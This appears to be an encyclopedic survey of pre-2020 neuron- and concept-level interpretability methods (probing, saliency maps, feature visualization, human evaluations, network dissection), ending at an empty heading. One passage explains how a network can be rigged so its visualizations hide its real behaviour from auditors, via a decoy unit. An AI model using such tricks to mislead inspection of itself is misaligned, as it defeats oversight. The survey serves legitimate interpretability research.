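# Neuron-level and concept-based interpretation of vision and language networks before 2020, and whether circuits research repackaged it

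## Units, directions and concepts in a trained network

Neuron-level and concept-based interpretation is a group of methods for finding out what the internal parts of an artificial neural network stand for. A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into an output, such as the label "zebra" or a guess at the next word. It does this in layers, each of which multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and passes new numbers on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, but nobody decides what each number inside the network should mean. Between about 2009 and 2019, researchers in computer vision and language processing developed ways to work out these meanings after training.

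The basic object of this research is the unit, or neuron, a component of a layer that outputs a number, called its activation, for a given input. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, list "features", "experts" and "units" as other names for neurons. In most of this work, a concept is a property that people can name and label in examples, such as "striped", "wheel" or "plural". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, prefer a wider definition, under which a network may hold concepts that no human has a word for. That may well be right, but the methods of the 2010s had little way of finding such concepts, since nearly all of them relied on labelled examples or on a person looking at pictures.

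### Channels, cell states and how to overwrite them

Image networks of the 2010s consist mostly of convolutional layers. Each layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, or across the output of the layer below, and multiplies and adds at every position. This produces a map of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the local patch matches the filter and low values elsewhere. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, list the sizes for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. An early block outputs 256 channels of 28 by 28 numbers, and the last block outputs 2,048 channels of 7 by 7. The later layers therefore record position less precisely but can represent more kinds of thing. In a convolutional network, "unit" usually means a whole channel. Its activation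 is then a map, which researchers often reduce to one number by taking the average or the maximum.

A recurrent language network works through a text one word or one character at a time and carries a list of numbers forward from step to step. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design of the period, that list includes the cell state. Each number in the cell state is a unit, and at every step the network updates it by the rule

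c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

where c is the unit, g is a candidate new value, and f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that fix how much of the old value stays and how much of the new one comes in. With f near 1 and i near 0 a value can survive for hundreds of characters, long enough to keep a record that a quotation mark is still open. In 2015 Karpathy and colleagues went through such units by hand and found some that tracked quotes, brackets and the length of the line, as Barez and colleagues recount.

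Reading an activation is easy: run the network on an input and copy out the number. Overwriting one takes a little more. The experimenter stops the computation partway, puts a different number in the unit's place and lets the later layers carry on from there. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the result as an "indirect effect":

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

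Here x is the input, z the unit, z₁ its natural value, z₂ the replacement, and m the output being measured. If the probability of "zebra" is 0.9 in the ordinary run and 0.6 with the unit at zero, the effect is 0.3. The replacement can be zero, the unit's mean over many inputs, or its value on some other input. Setting a unit to zero or another fixed value is called ablation. The choice of replacement matters because a unit that normally stays around 5 may never be zero in ordinary use, and zeroing it then gives the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

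### A property on one unit, or across two

Take a layer with just two units and a set of pictures in which an object may be striped or plain, and round or angular. The tidy arrangement would have unit 1 at 1 for stripes and unit 2 at 1 for roundness, with zeros otherwise. But the layer could equally well hold the same facts like this:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 + unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
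|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain, angular | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| striped, angular | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| plain, round | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| striped, round | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Unit 1 has the value 1 for both a striped box and a plain ball, so its activation alone does not show whether an object has stripes. The sum of the two units is 3 for objects with stripes and 1 for those without, so we can use it to tell them apart. We can use the difference between the units in the same way to identify round objects. A direction is a weighted combination of units like these, which we can write as a vector of weights, (1, 1) for stripes and (1, −1) for roundness. A single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight, (1, 0) or (0, 1).

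Coding is local when one unit represents a concept and distributed when several units represent it together, a distinction that Hinton and colleagues set out in 1986. Sajjad and colleagues call the corresponding units "focused neurons" and "group neurons". The difference matters for ablation. Zeroing unit 1 in the table disrupts the readings for both stripes and roundness. Removing only stripes requires subtracting half the sum from each unit, which makes the sum zero for every picture and leaves the difference unchanged.

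In an early study, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether individual units are more meaningful than random directions in a layer's activation space. Researchers usually interpreted unit i by finding the images x that maximize ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where φ(x) is the list of activations in a layer and eᵢ is the vector that picks out unit i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v. On a network for handwritten digits, and on AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, the top images for a random direction shared as much visible meaning as the top images for a unit. They concluded that "it is the space, rather than the individual units", that carries the semantic content.

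The evidence for this was rows of images that readers judged by eye. In a layer that already groups similar images together, the images that score highest along almost any direction will resemble one another, so the test may reveal more about the layer than about the direction. But *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites later measurements in which single units matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. There is also a mechanical reason to expect units to be somewhat special, since networks of this kind apply their non-linear step (typically, replacing negative values with zero) to each unit separately.

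Units can be better than random directions without being the best directions available. Many units are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) shows a unit for which the most activating image blends a yellow dog with a bathtub. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites polysemanticity as a main reason many researchers came to prefer directions to units, along with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer stores more features than it has units.

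### Responding, being decodable, being used

A claim that a network "has" a concept can mean at least three things. It can mean that a unit responds to the concept, with high activation when the concept is present and low activation when it is absent. It can mean that the concept is decodable, so that its presence can be determined from the whole layer's activations. Or it can mean that the network uses the concept, so that changing the relevant activations changes the output in the expected way. In the table above, no single unit responds cleanly to stripes, but stripes are perfectly decodable. Whether the network uses them depends on the later layers. If the next layer computes only unit 1 minus unit 2, stripes have no effect on the output.

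The standard tool for measuring decodability is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations without changing the network. For a yes-or-no concept, it computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A positive result means yes. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. For stripes in the table, w = (1, 1) and b = −2 would work. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, they probed for the classes of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and the error fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. Later blocks have more channels, which give a probe more inputs, but the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 among the six blocks with 1,024 channels each.

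This result shows that deeper layers arrange information about the image so that a probe can read it more easily. They cannot add information about the image that earlier layers lacked. A good score also doesn't show that training produced the arrangement. Alain and Bengio found that in a digit classifier with random, untrained weights, the probe error already dropped from 8% to 2%. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, which subtracts the probe's score on random labels from its score on real ones. A probe with a high score on real labels and a small difference has probably memorized its training examples. Belinkov adds that the researcher must choose the concept in advance, a limitation that no control removes.

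A probe's success at decoding a property is weak evidence that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes for properties such as tense scored about the same whether or not the network's training task required the property. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested directly whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses a given property. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT's final layer predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the 768-dimensional activations.

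| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

In the bottom row, a probe finds phrase starts easily, but removing them does no harm. Part of speech seems to matter a good deal, because removing it does much more damage than the random control. The row for grammatical relations deserves less weight than Elazar and colleagues give it, because removing 738 of 768 directions does nearly the same damage whichever ones are removed.

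The bottom row has more than one reading. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by this point. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), which reports a similar null result, raises the possibility that such procedures remove too little, or that the network stores the information redundantly. But Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues shifted a language model's activations in the direction a probe indicated, and the model got better at sentences that test whether verb and subject agree in number. Evidently networks use some decodable properties and not others, and only an intervention can show which. Harding (2023) includes use in the definition of representation, as one of three conditions for saying that a system represents something. *Representation in large language models*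 (2025) objects that this ties every such claim to a particular task and so makes it less general.

### Saliency maps and the doubts about them

The main alternative to studying a network's internals was the saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel or word of the input affects one output. The simplest version uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for a class would change with a tiny change in each pixel of the image x. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). For a photograph, it is a grid the size of the image, and a plot of it often shows a recognizable outline of the object. Many variants that gave cleaner pictures appeared during the 2010s.

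A clean-looking saliency map is poor evidence that the map explains what a network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains what the network learned should change as this happens. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how many layers the experimenters randomized. The unchanged maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training. In a second test, networks trained on shuffled labels still produced some maps that an analyst might have accepted as legitimate.

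The sanity checks discredited only some saliency methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do respond to randomized weights. But even a sound map can be ambiguous. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could mean stripes, fur or the curve of the belly, and the viewer has to guess which. Internal units and directions promised to reduce this ambiguity, because a researcher can compare them with labelled concepts over thousands of images and can also overwrite them. Been Kim co-wrote the sanity checks paper and, in the same year, was lead author of the paper on concept activation vectors, which test a classifier for a concept the user chooses.

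### From 2009 to 2020

The surveys by Barez and colleagues and Sajjad and colleagues supply most of the following dates.

- 2009: Erhan and colleagues synthesize images that drive a chosen unit as high as possible, a technique known as activation maximization.
- 2013–2014: Szegedy and colleagues question the special status of single units. Zeiler and Fergus visualize the filters of AlexNet, and Simonyan and colleagues apply gradient saliency maps to image classifiers.
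- 2015–2016: Karpathy and colleagues inspect LSTM units. Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, train probes on word vectors; Alain and Bengio do the same for image networks.
- 2017: Bau and colleagues match units to labelled concepts (network dissection). Researchers at OpenAI report a single unit that tracks the sentiment of product reviews. Olah and colleagues publish their feature visualization work in *Distill*, an online journal.
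- 2018: Concept activation vectors and the sanity checks appear.
- 2019: Dalvi and colleagues rank the units of language networks by the weights of a probe, and Lakretz and colleagues ablate units one at a time in an LSTM.
- 2020: Olah and colleagues begin the circuits articles in *Distill*, which trace the weights that connect one feature of an image network to the next.

Critics argue that the circuits articles, and the sparse autoencoders that came after them, gave new names, such as "mechanistic interpretability", to units, probes and concept vectors that vision and language researchers already had. Defenders reply that tracing the weights between features, and later extracting millions of features without labels, is a different research program.

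## Feature visualization: images made to excite a unit

The oldest of these methods rests on a simple idea: to learn what a unit responds to, find the input that makes it respond most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, first considered searching the training images. That leaves the researcher to decide how many top images to keep and to guess what they have in common. So they searched among all possible images instead, including ones that no camera ever took. Writing h(x) for the unit's activation on an image x, they looked for

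x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number, which Erhan and colleagues set to the average norm of the images in the dataset. The search begins with random pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. Each step computes the gradient of the activation, ∂h/∂x, moves the image a little way in that direction, and rescales it to norm ρ. The search stops when the activation no longer rises by much. They named the procedure activation maximization.

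A first-layer unit shows why the norm limit is needed. Before any non-linear step, the unit computes w·x + b, which for a given norm of x is largest when x points in the same direction as w. Take an image of two pixels, with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and ρ = 1. The image (1, 0) gives an activation of 3, and (0, 1) gives 4. The image (0.6, 0.8), which is w divided by its own length, gives 5, the highest activation for any image of norm 1. So the best image is a copy of the unit's weights, differing only in brightness. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, states the problem without the limit, but that version has no solution for this unit, because doubling every pixel value doubles the activation.

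For deeper units there is no such formula, and the search could end at a different image each time. Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine random starts on networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even in the third layer. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units in its layer, and usually only the intended unit responded strongly. These networks were small, and their images were at most 28 by 28 pixels. The search was much harder to control on the photograph classifiers of the following decade.

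Two early applications made the method well known. In 2012 Le and colleagues at Google trained a very large network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found a unit that responded to cat faces. Searching for the input that most excited this unit, under a norm limit, produced a blurry cat's face. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the output of an image classifier, replacing the norm limit with a penalty. They maximized S(x) − λ‖x‖², where S is the score for a class such as "goose" and λ sets the penalty's strength. For the linear unit above, this gives x = w/(2λ), which again points along the weights. Their class images showed ghostly parts of the object, often repeated across the picture.

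### Getting rid of the noise

On a large classifier, the plain search mostly produces fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but looks like nothing recognizable. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularization methods, which are extra terms or steps that steer the search towards more natural images, because earlier versions had given less recognizable pictures. Many groups added their own methods. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) sorted these methods into families and combined the ones that worked best. They used GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and mostly maximized the activation of a whole channel.

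Part of the noise seems to come from the way such networks shrink an image. Some layers move their filters two or more pixels at a time, and others keep one number for each small block. When the gradient travels back through these layers, some pixels get a systematically larger share than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the effect. They also connect it with adversarial examples, which are images with small, often invisible changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

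A norm limit cannot remove this noise. A row of pixels 0, 1, 0, 1 has exactly the same norm as 0, 0, 1, 1, although the first is speckle and the second is an edge. One remedy is to penalize the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. It is 3 for the first row and 1 for the second. The search then maximizes

h(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

where TV is the total variation and the two λs set the strength of each penalty. Blurring the image a little at each step has a similar effect. Both remedies have the same drawback, which is that real edges also contain high frequencies, so the search suppresses some of what the unit may actually detect.

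Another remedy is to move the image randomly before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Even small movements helped a good deal, because speckle that works only when it lines up with the network's sampling grid loses its effect after a small shift, while a shape such as a dog's ear remains recognizable.

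The remaining technique changes how the search moves but keeps the same objective. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each one. Olah and colleagues let the search adjust these strengths instead of the pixels, and scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in natural photographs, so under this scaling the same adjustment changes a broad wave more than a fine one. If it changes the broad wave ten times as much, the gradient for that wave is also ten times as large, and a step of plain gradient ascent changes it a hundred times as much. Similarly, they measured how the colour channels vary together in the training set and removed that correlation.

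Olah and colleagues called this last step preconditioning. The best image is the same in either set of coordinates, but the change of coordinates alters the path the search takes. In practice the search never quite finishes (they ran 2,560 steps), so the path affects which image it reaches. They could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also favours a different kind of image. This matters for interpretation because a viewer wants to know how much of a smooth, attractive picture comes from the unit and how much from the settings.

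They placed these choices on a spectrum by how strongly they regularize the image. With no regularization, the result is an adversarial example. At the other end, the researcher searches the dataset for real photographs that strongly activate the unit. Close to that end are methods that search only among images from a second network trained to generate realistic pictures. These give the most lifelike results, but then it is unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator.

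### Several facets, and random directions

A single best image can mislead even when it is clear. For one GoogLeNet unit, the ordinary search produced something like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Olah and colleagues then made several images at once and added a diversity term that rewarded differences between them. For each image a, they computed a table G(a), whose entry in row i and column j is the product of channels i and j, summed over all positions. This table records which patterns occur together in an image but not where they occur. The diversity term is

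C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(G(a), G(b))

where the cosine is 1 for tables that are proportional to one another and smaller for tables that differ. Maximizing C along with the activations pushes the images apart. Some of the new images for the dog unit had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

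The diversity term pushes the images to differ from one another, which can add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes. It also separates facets less neatly than a person sorting photographs would. But it exposed polysemantic units, including one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that single units may not be the right things to interpret.

The same search works for any direction in a layer, since a weighted sum of activations has a gradient too. Adding a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics gave a black-and-white mosaic. Olah and colleagues found that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than single units. This puts them between Szegedy and colleagues, who found random directions just as meaningful, and the 2017 network dissection paper, whose rotation experiment favoured single units. Their comparison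 is an impression, since the article gives no rates and they picked its pictures of random directions for being interpretable. They wrote that they had almost no clue how to choose meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones exist.

### Tests with people

Until 2020, the main evidence that these pictures helped anyone was that they looked informative. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether they helped people predict a channel's activation in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a given GoogLeNet channel and nine that weakly activated it. The references were either synthetic images made by the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet. The participant then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's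 range, activated the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and close to half the time with none. With photographs they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people. Experts did no better than lay people, and scores were only slightly, and not significantly, better for units that looked especially interpretable than for random ones. The last result is evidence against the old suspicion that published visualizations look convincing only because researchers select the best.

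One possible objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should show how a unit behaves on natural inputs. That is fair, but the test still doesn't establish what the participants learned. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will show whole dogs, and a participant who simply looks for a dog will usually be right. A synthetic image might isolate the eye and still lead to lower scores on this test. Olah and colleagues had claimed that optimization provides this kind of isolation by separating what causes an activation from what merely appears alongside the cause.

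Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should pick the copy with the eyes uncovered. Each of five groups of 50 online participants saw a different kind of reference image, or none.

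| Test | Photographs | Synthetic images | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 92% | 82% | near 50% |
| Second experiment, same display | 91% | 72% | – |
| Second experiment, one strong image only | 73% | about 65% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 66–67% | about 67% | 60% |

The synthetic images helped, but no more than photographs did, and combining the two or blurring the photographs around the important patch made no real difference. Simple rules that used no references, such as always keeping the main object visible, reached about 63%. The test left little room for higher scores, as two of the researchers who designed it scored only 1 to 6 points above the online participants. A large square also cannot easily separate an eye from the face around it. The result is best read as a failure to find the promised causal advantage,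 in a test where a small advantage would have been hard to detect.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) examined whether larger or better networks are easier to interpret by repeating the first kind of test on nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did on every network tested with both.

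Their harder version is more worrying for both methods. For two networks, they drew the test images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of using the most extreme photographs in the dataset. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. This suggests that people had learned something about what activates a unit most strongly but little about the rest of its range.

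The comparison between networks is less reliable for synthetic images than for photographs. Researchers had tuned the visualization method mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its main settings for each network but could not redo every design choice, so a lower score on a newer network may be due to a poorer image rather than a less interpretable unit. The one exception they found to the general decline was a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which gave much more useful synthetic images than its ordinary counterpart, as one would expect if adversarial speckle is part of the problem.

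### Networks whose visualizations mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether someone could build a network whose visualizations have nothing to do with its behaviour. They could, and with little effort. Images in the middle of a visualization search look unlike photographs, so a small classifier can tell the two apart, in their case with 99.49% accuracy. They wired such a classifier into the network. In outline, the manipulated unit computes

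A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, F is the original unit, D is a decoy, k is a large constant, and E is 1 for photographs and 0 for visualization inputs. Say F is 7, D is 40 and k is 1,000. On a photograph, the first term is ReLU(40 − 1,000) = 0 and the second is 7, so A behaves like the original unit. During visualization, the first term is 40 and the second is 0, so the search climbs towards whatever image excites the decoy. Geirhos and colleagues used this to make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa. In another experiment, they swapped the visualizations of an entire output layer, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet went from 69.1% to 68.7%.

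Another trick did not need a classifier. Synthetic images usually drive a unit far beyond any value that photographs produce, so the researchers added a component that stays at zero until the activation passes that level. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change. Both tricks matter mainly for audits, where a company might have a reason to hide something in the network it hands over, and they are not evidence that ordinary training produces such circuits.

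Geirhos and colleagues compared how GoogLeNet, an ordinary network, processes photographs of a class and the synthetic image for that class. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic crocodile were no closer to those for crocodile photographs than the activations for flower or pizza photographs were. Only the later layers showed a resemblance. This suggests that the search finds images that produce a class score through unusual intermediate activations. But the comparison covered only the output units, and two inputs can differ greatly in early layers and still share the feature that a later unit detects.

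They also found channels in ordinary ResNets, including 156 in ResNet-50, that never activate on any image in the ImageNet training set. Visualizations of these silent channels look as detailed as those of other channels. A channel that is always zero on these images contributes nothing to classifying them, so a detailed visualization is not by itself evidence that the network uses what it shows.

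Their theoretical result concerns whether even a perfect visualization guarantees that we can predict a unit's activation on a new image. Such a visualization would give the images with the highest and lowest activation, along with both values. A two-pixel example shows why prediction is still difficult. Let each pixel lie between 0 and 1, and compare the units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualizations are identical. Yet on the image (1, 0), the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

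The linear unit at the start of this section did not have this problem because limiting the image's norm made the best image a copy of the weights. When only the range of each pixel is limited, the best image shows only the sign of each weight. For neural networks in general, Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of predicting the activation for a new image from the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activation. Such a method also can't guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether the new activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. The result still holds if we know that the function is piecewise linear, or that it only rises as its inputs rise. The exceptions are very simple: constant functions, linear functions of a single input, and, for the easier question only, functions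 that change slowly enough.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that visualization reveals a unit's overall behaviour, because for any unit there is another possible unit with the same extremes and very different behaviour somewhere. It does not prove that training produces such a unit, or that the errors fall on photographs anyone would encounter. It is compatible with the 82% in the first human test, since beating chance on average requires no guarantee in the worst case. The argument applies equally to a row of top photographs, which also shows only the extreme of a unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues deny that visualization is a "dead end" and suggest building networks with simpler units. As very preliminary support, they report that people did better on units for which the visualization search began along a straighter path.

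### Pictures as hypotheses

Defenders can reply that a visualization suggests hypotheses, which other tests must then check. This position predates the criticism. In 2017, Olah and colleagues checked their dog-fur hypothesis against photographs and wrote that feature visualization "by itself" would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. The circuits articles of 2020 likewise use feature visualization as one of several arguments that certain units detect curves.

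The reply works well against Geirhos and colleagues. Running a silent channel on the dataset quickly shows that it never activates, and the Mona Lisa unit fails the same check. The reply works less well against the human tests. If top photographs are at least as good a guide to a unit's behaviour, and require only a search through the dataset, then the synthetic image needs another justification. Researchers can use synthetic images in ways they can't use photographs, such as to study what would have to change in an image for a second unit to activate as well, or to look for inputs that the dataset does not contain. The human tests did not measure those uses. They tested whether synthetic images improve causal understanding, and found no improvement.

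Recent work has mostly tried to improve the pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that earlier methods gave few interpretable results on larger networks such as ResNets, and presents MACO, a method that avoids a strong model of what images look like. MACO keeps the strength of each of the waves that make up the image at that of a typical image and adjusts only the phase, which sets where the wave's peaks fall. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that MACO and the 2017 method still produce repetitive patterns on modern networks. They replaced maximization with a search for an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, such as the training patches that most excite the unit. For units inside the network, the search also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit, so that grass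 does not appear in the picture for a bird's beak merely because birds often stand on grass.

VITAL's images are much more recognizable than those made by earlier methods. Görgün and colleagues gave class visualizations from a ResNet-50 to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with words. CLIP picked the right class for 6.7% of the images made by the 2017 method, 12.9% of MACO's and 66.6% of VITAL's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. VITAL also beat the other methods in a study with 58 people. However, the main tasks in that study compared synthetic images with one another, so they don't show whether VITAL's images would beat plain photographs on the 2020 test. Because VITAL copies the statistics of the top photographs, it is also much closer to the photograph end of the 2017 spectrum, where a picture may include things that merely accompany the cause. The relevance weights reduce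 that risk only to the extent that the relevance estimates are accurate.

Activation maximization has changed less than what researchers apply it to. *SALVE* (2025) uses it on features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from an image network. The search starts from random noise, penalizes the image's norm and total variation, and randomly transforms the image before each step, much as researchers did for single units a decade earlier.

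## Network dissection: matching units to labelled concepts

A person still has to name what a row of top images has in common. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) turned this naming step into an experiment in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They compared two networks with essentially the AlexNet design. One had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The other had learned, without any object labels, to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery.

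For each unit, the researchers took the 60 images that activated it most, highlighted the region responsible in each, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers described the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images to which the unit responded very negatively, and workers had to reject these before they could submit. A unit's precision was the share of its images that fitted the theme, and around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

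The last convolutional stage of the scene network had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each tuned to a particular type of lamp. It had more object detectors than the network trained on objects. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the usefulness of objects for recognizing scenes, since a bed is good evidence of a bedroom. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for recognizing a scene, but only 0.54 with how common it was in photographs. Of the 256 units in that stage, 115 did not detect objects, and the researchers could not say whether those units had failed to finish learning or represented scenes by texture or parts.

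Having workers label units is slow, and their free-text answers are hard to compare between networks. Three years later, much the same group replaced the workers with a labelled dataset.

### Broden and the overlap score

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues merged five existing image collections into one dataset, Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), which covers 1,197 concepts in six categories.

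| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while most others mark exact pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

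The method treats every unit as if its job were to colour in one of these concepts. It runs all the Broden images through the network and records the unit's map of activations for each. It then finds a threshold Tₖ for unit k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

A late layer's map may be only 13 by 13 numbers, so the method enlarges it to the size of the labelled image, filling in the new positions by interpolation. The positions at or above the threshold form the unit's mask, Mₖ(x). If L_c(x) is the set of pixels in image x with the label c, the score of unit k for concept c is the intersection over union:

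IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Both sums run over the images that have at least one label from the same category as c. Suppose the mask has 100 pixels in total, the concept region has 400, and they share 60. The union is then 100 + 400 − 60 = 440 pixels, and the score is 60/440, or about 0.14.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the unit's score for that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the unit with the highest-scoring one. They summarize a layer by counting its unique detectors, the number of different concepts that its units detect, so fifteen units that detect buildings add only one to the count.

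The threshold limits how high a score can go. In the example, a mask entirely inside the concept region would still score only 100/400, or 0.25. The limit is much lower for a common concept. If a colour filled an eighth of all pixels, a mask covering 0.5% of them could score at most 0.005/0.125, or 0.04, so no unit could pass as a detector for it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer journal version by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), singles out bus and aeroplane units with scores above 0.25 as especially good.

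### The human check

To find out whether the labels made sense, Bau and colleagues used Mechanical Turk again. They took an AlexNet trained on Places and the phrases people had written for its units in the 2014 work, and kept only the units whose phrase other raters accepted. They then showed raters 15 images with the most active patches highlighted, along with either the human phrase or the dissection label, and asked whether the words described most of the patches. The raters did not know where the words came from.

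| Layer | Units kept | Human phrase accepted | Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, against 91% for human phrases. These figures exclude the 62 conv5 units that people could not describe convincingly. In the journal version's breakdown by type of concept, dissection labels did slightly better than human phrases on conv5's scene units (86% against 81%) and much worse on its texture units (39% against 96%). In the first layer, Broden's colours and textures were a poor match for what the units responded to. Some disagreements are about how to describe a unit. For a conv4 unit that people had labelled "horizontal lines",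 the method's label was "crosswalk", because Broden has a label for crosswalks but apparently none for horizontal lines.

### What raises and lowers the count

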